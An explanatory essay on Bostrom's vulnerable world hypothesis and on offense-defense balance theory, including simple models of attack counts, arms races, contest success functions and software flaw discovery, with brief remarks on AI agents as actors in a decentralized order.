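# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the durability of defensive advantage among AI agents

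## What is a vulnerable world, and what is a defensive advantage?

The vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), holds that continued invention will at some point produce capabilities that devastate civilization almost by default, unless civilization first changes how it governs itself. The hypothesis belongs to the study of global catastrophic risk, but it also relates to an older question in military theory about whether the tools of a given period make it easier to attack or to defend. Both subjects matter in any world of many independent actors, because no one there can forbid everyone else from using a dangerous discovery.

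### Easy nukes

Bostrom introduces the idea of a vulnerable world by imagining a different history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, in a speech, had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later established that nobody can build an atomic bomb without several kilograms of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making these materials is hard and costly. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

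Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread it. Suppose he then reached President Roosevelt with Einstein's help, as he did in fact, and the US government banned nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Some of the physicists who lost their posts would correctly guess the reason. A few would tell friends, or publish in protest at the ban. Spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it independently anyway. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the probability that somebody acts tends to one as their number grows. If each of 500 physicists has an independent one percent chance of talking, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.99^500, or less than one percent.

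The government could instead restrict the materials. It could not realistically ban metal, but it could ban glass and seize batteries, though broken panes would remain scattered around for years and some people would hide what they had. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities enforce the ban with paid informants, house raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb from the scrap. Even then, the danger would return as society recovered, because people would remember the method or rediscover it when they studied physics again.

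The real history went better. The superpowers built up about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have had one. Bostrom gives some credit to treaties and nonproliferation efforts, but he attributes the outcome mostly to luck, because bombs happened to be hard to make. The comparison shows how much depended on a fact of physics that nobody chose or knew in advance, though it is not evidence that any technology is both as destructive as nuclear weapons and easy to make.

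### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom generalizes the story by picturing human creativity as an urn full of balls, each a possible invention. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, as nuclear weapons have been so far. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". "Technology" here includes ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines. As far as he can see, no civilization has yet drawn its own black ball, although European ships and weapons came close to being one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them.

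In the simplest version of the urn metaphor, the color of every ball is a complete surprise, but researchers often have some idea of where a line of work is heading. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their color. He also connects some of them with elastic bands, so that one discovery pulls out others, and replaces the single careful hand with a scuffling crowd of hands. The crowd is the most important change for a world of independent actors, because a suspicious ball then stays in the urn only if everyone leaves it there.

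Loosely put, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This version is stronger, because a black ball that research could never reach would make only the loose version true.

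The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Two of the three features Bostrom gives it are limits on governance. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping prohibited acts before they happen. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act; murder, for example, still happens in well-run countries. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake. The world is therefore partly anarchic within states as well as between them.

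The third feature is a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to such a residual and could not be deterred by any threat of punishment. In a world of about eight billion people, that would be more than eight thousand. They can do limited harm today, but in the easy nukes scenario each of them could destroy a city.

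Bostrom also defines "devastation" precisely. An event counts if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 percent of all people alive, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The nearest comparison for the economic threshold is the Great Depression, which cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less and was mostly over within a few years.

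Bostrom sets this threshold below human extinction. He wants a level of harm bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept more of either to avoid it. Civilization could therefore be devastated and remain decentralized. A world that lost 15 percent of its people could rebuild and still consist of independent states. It would also still have the technology that did the damage, and might be devastated by it again.

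### What the hypothesis leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident, on the available evidence, that it is false. The "unless" in the definition means that a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. A civilization might hold back the most dangerous research, change people's motives, or build up preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for the last two, but declines to say whether that reason outweighs the objections to them.

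In the altered history, the vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy way to make a bomb. It ends if protection becomes good enough to keep the damage tolerable at a reasonable price, or if civilization regresses so far that nobody can make the weapon any more. Regress may not be enough, since stockpiles can outlast the ability to replace them. If no protective technology is possible and the capability is never lost, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suspects that nuclear weapons may allow no such protection. A society can still stabilize a vulnerability that it cannot end, by changing its institutions so that the danger persists without leading to catastrophe.

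How long a vulnerability stays open depends on how quickly both sides make discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers very rapid progress driven by AI, anticipates that in a "technology explosion" the yearly risk of global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years, though it grants that technology can also protect. In the urn metaphor, many actors would be drawing balls quickly, and a protective ball drawn a few years after the dangerous one might come too late.

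Defenders who are losing can hope for better tools only until technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as the attainment of capabilities close to the maximum economic productivity and control over nature that could feasibly be achieved. The sewing needle is an everyday example within its own small field, since nobody expects a much better one. If attackers still have the advantage at maturity, defenders gain nothing by waiting for a protective invention.

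### Attack, defense and what people can afford

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Nearly all accounts agree on this but differ on where the concept applies, according to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). The balance is usually expressed as a ratio of spending. In an example the paper takes from the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, if a state has to invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) likewise compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

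A bicycle lock works the same way. If a $50 lock forces a thief to bring a $150 grinder, the balance is 3:1 in the owner's favor. But the grinder will cut every lock on the street, so a thief who wants any bicycle is much better off than one who wants a particular bicycle. Garfinkel and Dafoe insist for this sort of reason that a balance is always relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so asking whether "technology" favors attack makes little sense without saying who is attacking whom, and for what.

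The term "offense dominant" can also mislead. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Stephen Van Evera remarks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses the term for periods when offense is easier than usual. Many societies have lived through such periods. Easy nukes would favor offense far more, because a few dollars' worth of materials could destroy a city that perhaps no amount of money could protect.

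A defensive advantage is a condition in which actors of ordinary strength can afford to protect themselves. A household has one if a solid door and a lock keep burglars out, but not if it would need armed guards around the clock. This is related to the offense-defense balance, but a balance that favors defense does not guarantee a defensive advantage. Suppose ten states have equal budgets and an attacker must always spend three times as much as its victim to win. No single state can overrun another, but four together can overrun a fifth. Conversely, attack may cost less than defense and a rich defender may still be able to afford ample protection, as banks do. The survival of many small actors depends on whether they can afford protection, and Bostrom applies much the same test when he says that a vulnerability closes once protection is reasonably affordable.

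A defensive advantage also depends on actors buying the protection they can afford. In computer security, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that results favorable to defenders assume companies will actually invest in defense, and that an attacker who makes some effort has the advantage over a defender who makes none, whatever the theory predicts. Tools often serve both sides. Software that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes shifts in the balance between offense and defense as sometimes unpredictable. A shift toward defense makes harms less likely and less severe.

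### One authority or many

A decentralized order is a lasting arrangement of many independent actors in which no single authority can overrule them all. The English language is an everyday example, since its speakers keep it usable without an academy that can make them all change a word. The system of sovereign states is the example with the highest stakes. A decentralized order need not be semi-anarchic in every respect. If states policed their own territories perfectly but had no government above them, the first feature of the semi-anarchic default condition, limited preventive policing, would be gone, but the order would still be decentralized.

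The contrasting case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that almost nobody notices. Many kinds of independent agents could live inside it and do much as they please, while the singleton keeps final authority.

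Bostrom also applies the term "singleton" more broadly. Advanced cultures would together count as one if they all came to share the same basic values, and so might a population that followed a single self-enforcing moral code under which members favor those who comply. A singleton can therefore be very similar to a decentralized order. A world of many agents that reliably stopped anyone from using a black ball might have no ruler but still have a code that overrides every one of them. Anyone who proposes that independent actors could protect themselves by cooperating therefore has to say how binding the cooperation would be.

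Without such an overriding power, a decentralized order seems to need defenses that hold against every technology anyone will ever discover, while an attacker needs only one technology that defeats them. Computer security has a small version of this problem. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it, attackers have to find a single weakness, while defenders have to build a perfectly secure system. The parallel is imperfect because a company that suffers an ordinary break-in loses some money and carries on. To threaten civilization, a technology would have to be destructive enough to reach the threshold of devastation, and someone willing to use it would have to get hold of it before protection was in place.

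The question becomes harder if many of the independent actors are AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose their own sequences of actions to pursue goals. Such agents might discover new attacks and build new defenses faster than people do, and their motives may fall outside the recognizably human range that the hypothesis assumes. Whether a single exception to defensive advantage would end this kind of order depends on how likely one is to appear before technological maturity, and on whether the first actors affected could contain the damage before it reached the rest.

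## Which kinds of discovery could devastate a decentralized civilization?

Bostrom sorts the discoveries that could devastate civilization into four types, according to who does the damage and why. In Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that a few people with unusual motives are enough, as could happen if nuclear weapons were easy to make. In Type-2a, a handful of powerful actors have reason to use a terrible weapon first. In Type-2b, millions of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. In Type-0, the technology has a danger that nobody expects. Only Type-1 depends on rare malicious actors, so a world in which nobody wished to destroy anything could still be devastated by the other three types.

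### When destruction becomes easy

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Someone discovers the method, and the knowledge and materials spread until ordinary people can use it. A few of those people will, and Bostrom lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their possible reasons. After the first attack, everyone would know it could be done, so more people would think of doing it.

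The easier a weapon is to use, the less destructive it has to be to devastate civilization. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, and he doubts that this would amount to a vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. He thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, since one success anywhere would be enough to destroy it. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

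If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a single person probably could not destroy civilization, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. But hundreds of people could each destroy one city without ever having met.

### How many attackers, and how much damage?

Most of the 8,000 or so people in the apocalyptic residual would lack the skill, money or materials for most weapons. If 1 percent had the means and each attacked once, there would be 80 attacks. To reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, each attack would have to kill 15 million people, roughly the population of a very large metropolitan area. The required damage falls as more of the residual gains the means:

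| Members of the residual with the means | Attacks | Deaths per attack needed for devastation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 percent | 800 | 1.5 million |
| 1 percent | 80 | 15 million |
| One person | 1 | 1.2 billion |

These figures assume that nobody learns from the first attacks how to stop the later ones. They also leave out the economic threshold, which 80 ruined cities might reach with far fewer deaths.

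In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) models how long a civilization would survive if a single attack could end it. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is each one's chance of triggering it in a given year. If they act independently, civilization survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

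To estimate roughly how large E could become, Sotos counted scientists. Up to about 180,000 people wrote or co-wrote five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. They cannot end civilization today, but they might be able to use a dangerous technique if someone discovered one. Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had a one in ten million chance of acting in a given year, civilization's median survival would be about 700 years, but the risk of its ending would reach 1 percent within the first ten years.

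Sotos also imagines a future in which hospitals employ a million people to engineer therapeutic viruses. Keeping the risk to 1 percent over ten years would then require P to be below one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature. However, the model holds E and P constant, while a good defense would lower E.

### Would a smaller residual help?

Bostrom expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers a future technology would require. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. A technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people might then be about equally likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Even the weakest of these weapons would need only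 1,200 attackers to kill 1.2 billion people, so a residual of 4,000 could do it as surely as one of 8,000, if all its members had the weapon. Halving the residual from 8,000 matters only if the technology requires between 4,001 and 8,000 attackers.

Suppose the number of attackers needed is log-uniform between 1 and some large number M, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If R attackers exist, the probability that they are enough is ln R / ln M. Halving R lowers this to (ln R − ln 2) / ln M, a relative cut of ln 2 / ln R, whatever M is. For R = 8,000, that is 0.693/8.987, or about 7.7 percent. Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 percent corresponds to values of R from about a million down to about a thousand. If only 80 people had the means, halving their number would cut the risk by about 16 percent.

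In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P doubles the median survival time. The two results differ because the calculation above starts with thousands of people who are both willing and able to attack, and removing half of them still leaves thousands. When a technology is hard to use, there may be no such person. A group of 10,000 specialists has only about a 1 percent chance of including one of Bostrom's one-in-a-million people, and halving the residual would halve that chance. Bostrom therefore sees more value in screening staff while a technique is new and only certain laboratories can use it. This could allow a few years for other countermeasures before the technique spreads.

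### The objection from rare motives

Hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe, and those who do may be too isolated or incompetent to cause one. Many terrorists have political goals that the end of civilization would ruin, so governments may be able to deter or bargain with them. Even groups that have sought nuclear weapons are not known to have obtained any, which is also mildly reassuring.

The objection is weak against the easy nukes scenario, because many separate crimes would together devastate civilization even if no attacker wanted a global catastrophe. An extortionist, for example, might destroy one city to make the next one pay. Bostrom compares such people to today's malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

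The rarity of the motive matters much more when a weapon is hard to make. At Bostrom's guessed rate of one in a million, a group of 180,000 experienced geneticists would have about a 16 percent chance of including at least one member of the residual. At one in a billion, the chance would be about 0.02 percent. These figures assume that dangerous people are as common among geneticists as elsewhere. Long training might put them off, but Sotos mentions that somebody might learn the skills in order to end civilization.

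His P also includes ineptitude and unsafe design, so well-meaning people add to the risk. He would count machine intelligences in E if they had the means, and an AI agent with carefully engineered values could still make a mistake. The rarity of malice is therefore a good reason to worry less about weapons that only a few careful experts can make, but not to dismiss weapons that are easy to make or that people could set off by accident.

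### When powerful actors gain by striking first

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. The danger comes from incentives that would lead normal leaders to attack, such as the wish to avoid being attacked first. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million actors capable of a nuclear first strike would ever choose one, a handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for alarm.

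Bostrom's "safe first strike" example changes a few facts about the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Missile submarines were especially useful for this because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Bostrom supposes instead that submarines are easy to track, that a nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area, and that missile launches are very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then destroy the other side and would escape, or at least expect to escape, almost unharmed. Fear alone could start a war, because even a leader who wanted peace would worry that the rival might strike, and would know that the rival had the same worry.

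Technology could also make aggression profitable. Some scholars think that conquest is less profitable than it used to be and that this has helped keep the peace. But new kinds of manufacturing might make land and raw materials valuable enough to fight over again.

The first of the altered facts may have been true for a while, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Scholars disagree about how dangerous the actual Cold War was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, while other prominent scholars think the risk was always very low.

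### When small harms add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating even if no single actor is powerful. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper, and the damage might stay hidden and then appear abruptly. Each driver or farmer would gain a little from burning fuel and would make no noticeable difference by stopping.

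Complex life might never have evolved on a planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide. Bostrom therefore offers a more realistic variant involving chlorofluorocarbons, synthetic gases that damage the ozone layer and trap a lot of heat. In this scenario, industry finds far more uses for them than it actually did, and the severe effects on the climate appear only later.

Even a weak temptation could be enough. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction X of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that an X of less than 1 percent might tempt half the population, though people may give up more to avoid doing harm than to do good. If greater altruism raised the threshold from 1 percent to 2 percent, it would save civilization only if the action was worth between 1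 and 2 percent of income.

### When nobody expects any harm

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands, forced 236 islanders and 28 American military personnel to leave, and contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen.

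Bostrom attributes the error to the lithium in the fuel. The designers thought that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more energy. *Castle Bravo*, from the think tank Brookings, also traces the error to the lithium. However, the public explanation may be incomplete, because exactly how and why the scientists miscalculated remains classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

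Nuclear scientists had relied on a much more important calculation a decade earlier. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. They indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. A report on the calculations still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. If the atmosphere had been flammable and physicists had overlooked this, as they later overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, the test would have ended life on Earth.

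Bostrom does not consider this a clean example of Type-0. If the calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of ignition, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter, the Americans might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. The incentive to race would then be partly to blame, which would make the case Type-2a. He thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could have the same structure, since a developer who waited might lose the lead to a more reckless one. In a true Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated actors would decide to proceed, because they would wrongly believe the benefits outweighed the harms.

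Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that sets off a reaction, turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" until the planet is destroyed. Physicists have examined this and related risks, such as vacuum decay, and found the chances negligible. Bostrom accepts their analysis but thinks a disaster would be far more likely to result from a hidden flaw in it than from bad luck.

A world government could make a Type-0 mistake as easily as anyone else. A decentralized order also faces what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When many actors share the same goals but judge the evidence separately, the most optimistic one decides what happens. If each of 50 laboratories had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly judging a disastrous experiment safe, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one would run it. By Bostrom's definition this would be a failure of coordination,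 since the laboratories could have avoided it by pooling their judgments.

### Collapse without a black ball

*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), by the risk researcher David Manheim, proposes that civilization could also collapse without drawing a black ball, by accumulating useful white and gray ones. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

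In Manheim's simplest model, a system fails if any of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…, which grows with each added part. In his example, an old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the farm would have about a 3 percent chance of failing, and the neighbors could often lend a replacement. A modern farm may need satellites, chip factories and remote servers. With 50 such inputs at 1 percent each, the chance would be about 40 percent. Many farms share these inputs and would fail together, and farmers cannot easily return to the old methods once the equipment and the people who could use it are gone.

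Manheim names three conditions under which such failures could bring down a civilization. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough for much complexity to build up between them. And the failures must either spread from one system to another or share a cause.

There is some evidence that separate businesses can be disrupted by a shared cause. When the 2011 tsunami closed a factory in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Businesses also tend to spend too little on resilience, because a firm can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others. Moderate spending could even make things worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed a weakness, so that the system keeps growing until a large failure occurs.

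The shortage of metallic paint makes hidden dependence credible, but it was far from the end of civilization and is weak evidence that fragility must keep growing until collapse is nearly certain. Manheim concedes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, and that farming is probably not yet at critical risk. He also accepts that his hypothesis would be wrong if resources became abundant enough to make resilience cheap, or if engineers became good at finding weak points in advance.

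The underspending on resilience resembles a Type-2b problem, but a collapse could begin with a single broken component. Better policing and more peaceful motives wouldn't help, because nobody has to break a law or wish anyone harm. Manheim recommends more research on technologies that increase resilience, and thinks that effective global governance could reduce the risk. Decentralization might also help if it led people to use different systems, much as an ecosystem is resilient when several species can fill the same role. However, politically independent governments and firms can still buy from the same factory.

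## What decides whether attack or defense has the advantage?

Many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) examines in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but states often cannot protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain, for example, once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it menaced other countries whether or not Britain meant them harm. If other states respond to such a threat by arming, every state may end up poorer and no more secure, even if all of them would have been happy to leave things as they were.

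In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

### Can others tell that a weapon is defensive?

Forts and fixed guns can keep an army out but cannot be used to occupy another country's land. Russia built its railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. States that can protect themselves this way become safer without threatening others. Peaceful states can then recognize one another, and if a state starts buying mobile heavy artillery, its neighbors have time to prepare.

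Most weapons are harder to classify. At disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack, even though they seem purely defensive because they can't be used until the enemy arrives. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Jervis concludes that almost no weapons are useful only for attack, but some are useful almost entirely for defense.

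AI mostly doesn't clearly favor attack or defense. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) regard advanced systems as generally neutral between the two, though the same system may favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

Jervis combines his two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
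|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Arms races are likely, and a crisis easily turns into a war | Arms still worry the neighbors, but peaceful states can often all be secure |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | Aggression is possible, but the buildup gives warning | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

He thinks that in most periods of history, offensive and defensive weapons have looked alike, but defense has been stronger because of fortifications and natural obstacles. If defense is strong enough and states are of similar size, aggression becomes "next to impossible", and the lack of a world government matters relatively little.

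That is the most hopeful case for a decentralized order, but it assumes that the actors are hard to destroy. When a friend feared that the British defeat at Saratoga in 1777 would ruin the country, Adam Smith replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation", meaning that a nation can survive a lot of damage. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what its neighbors do, but one that a single surprise attack could destroy may have to strike at the first sign of danger. Jervis therefore expects a world of small states to suffer more from anarchy than a world of large ones.

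### Measuring the balance

The cost ratio, the usual measure of the balance, has its greatest effect on arms races. Suppose one state spends $100 million on arms, and its rival can restore its safety for $50 million. The first state might respond with $25 million, and so on, until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If each response instead had to be 50% larger than the one before, the race would end only when one state gave up or attacked.

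Van Evera also considers the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. Neither measure works well for an attack that can partly succeed, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a third of a country's electricity, where the expected damage is more informative.

Garfinkel and Dafoe bring these measures together by writing the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. "Success" can mean territory taken, damage done or victory. An analyst can use F to find how much an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success, which gives a cost ratio, or can fix both investments and find the attacker's expected success.

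The incentive to strike first is a separate matter because it depends on the order in which the sides act. Jervis includes it in the balance between attack and defense, while Glaser and Kaufmann prefer to exclude it. Nuclear weapons show how much it can differ from the other measures. Almost no amount of spending can protect a city from them, so they favor attack by both cost and damage. But when both sides have missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and Jervis considers the result equivalent to a strong defense.

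Critics object that the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article partly to answer these objections, but more than twenty years later Blagden still asked, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), whether a meaningful balance exists.

History gives the critics some support. In 1914 most European leaders expected attack to bring a quick victory, but trenches and machine guns gave defense the advantage. Britain and France then expected defense to dominate the next war, but Germany overran France in 1940. The first analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that states should buy $20,000 missiles rather than $500,000 tanks, but the matter was unclear after further study.

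These failures are good evidence against claims to know the balance between attack and defense for a whole era. They are weaker evidence against an estimate for a narrow contest, such as missiles against a warship, because engineers can test how often an interceptor hits, though they can't run such a test on a technology that does not exist yet.

### How much does superiority pay?

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studies how long a society without a ruler can last. He treats anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, the miners and claim jumpers of the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

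In his model, each participant divides its resources between production and fighting. If two sides make fighting efforts F₁ and F₂, the first side's share of the contested resources is F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m). The exponent m, called decisiveness, determines how much a greater effort increases a side's share. A side that fights with twice its opponent's effort gets 59 percent if m = 0.5, 67 percent if m = 1, and 80 percent if m = 2.

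Decisiveness is related to the offense-defense balance but isn't quite the same, since F doesn't distinguish attacking from defending. A low m helps a weaker side keep more than its effort would otherwise earn, as good fortifications do.

According to *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, anarchy can last only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive. Decisiveness matters because each side uses the resources it wins in one round to fight the next. For example, if one side starts with 60 percent of the resources and both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, then at m = 0.5 the stronger side's share falls to 55 percent after one round and 53 percent after two, and the sides gradually become equal. At m = 2, its share rises to 69 percent, then 84 percent, then 96 percent. The dividing line in this example is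 m = 1, where the shares never change.

Incomes can fall too low even when nobody is winning, because fighting uses up effort that could have gone into production. Suppose N equal participants each choose the level of fighting that maximizes their own long-run output. If m is below 1, each spends a fraction m(N − 1)/(N − m) of its resources on fighting. For m = 0.5, that is one third with two participants and almost one half with a hundred. The arrangement fails if what remains is not enough to live on.

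When either condition fails, anarchy gives way to hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources for long. A singleton would be the extreme case of hierarchy.

A more recent contest model (Papazyan 2026) predicts worse outcomes for large groups. In the model, many lineages compete by accumulating power, which improves their chances in later conflicts. In large societies, power and resources generally end up in the hands of a few if nothing checks the competition. Such an oligarchy might still count as a decentralized order, but actors of ordinary strength would have no defensive advantage in it.

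Results like these depend on the formula for dividing the spoils. In a 1989 note, Hirshleifer pointed out that formulas based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts are only one of two basic families. Under a ratio formula, a side that doesn't fight loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort. In the other family, success depends on the difference between the efforts, so a side that doesn't fight may still keep something.

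### What happens when both sides spend more?

If both sides double their efforts, Hirshleifer's formula gives them the same shares as before. But Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many real contests, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their model of a ground invasion has a front with ten points where an attacker might break through, each with room for at most one division per side. At any point, the attacker loses twice as many troops as the defender has there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

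With two divisions on each side, the defender has a fifth of a division at every point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses two fifths of each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. With four divisions on each side, the attacker can strike at four points but loses four fifths of a division at each, so only 0.8 divisions get through. With five on each side, none get through. The attacker benefited from gaps in the line, which the defender can fill once it has enough troops.

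Such gaps lead to the same pattern in any contest where a well-covered point is safe and the defender can eventually cover every point. Missile defenders probably cannot cover every point. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, 4 percent of the missiles will get through on average. That is 0.4 missiles if the attacker fires ten, but 40 if it fires a thousand, even though the defender has also fired a hundred times as many interceptors. Filling the sky with interceptors might stop every missile, but they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better against a drone swarm because they can hover and coordinate, though this is far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

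### Searching for the same flaws

Software is a more hopeful case. Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as exploitable if an attacker has found it and the defenders have not. In their model, each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until it has found them all. A version with diminishing returns leads to much the same result.

Suppose a program has V flaws and each side searches with effort x, which gives it a probability of 1 − e^(−x) of finding any particular flaw. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw and the defender misses it is (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x). The expected number of exploitable flaws is therefore V(e^(−x) − e^(−2x)). It peaks at V/4, when x is about 0.69 and each side finds half the flaws, and then falls toward zero. For a program with 1,000 flaws, the figures are:

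| Search effort x | Flaws each side finds | Exploitable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 86 | Almost 100% |
| 0.69 | 500 | 250 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 865 | 117 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 993 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 999 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 1,000 | 0.05 | 4% |

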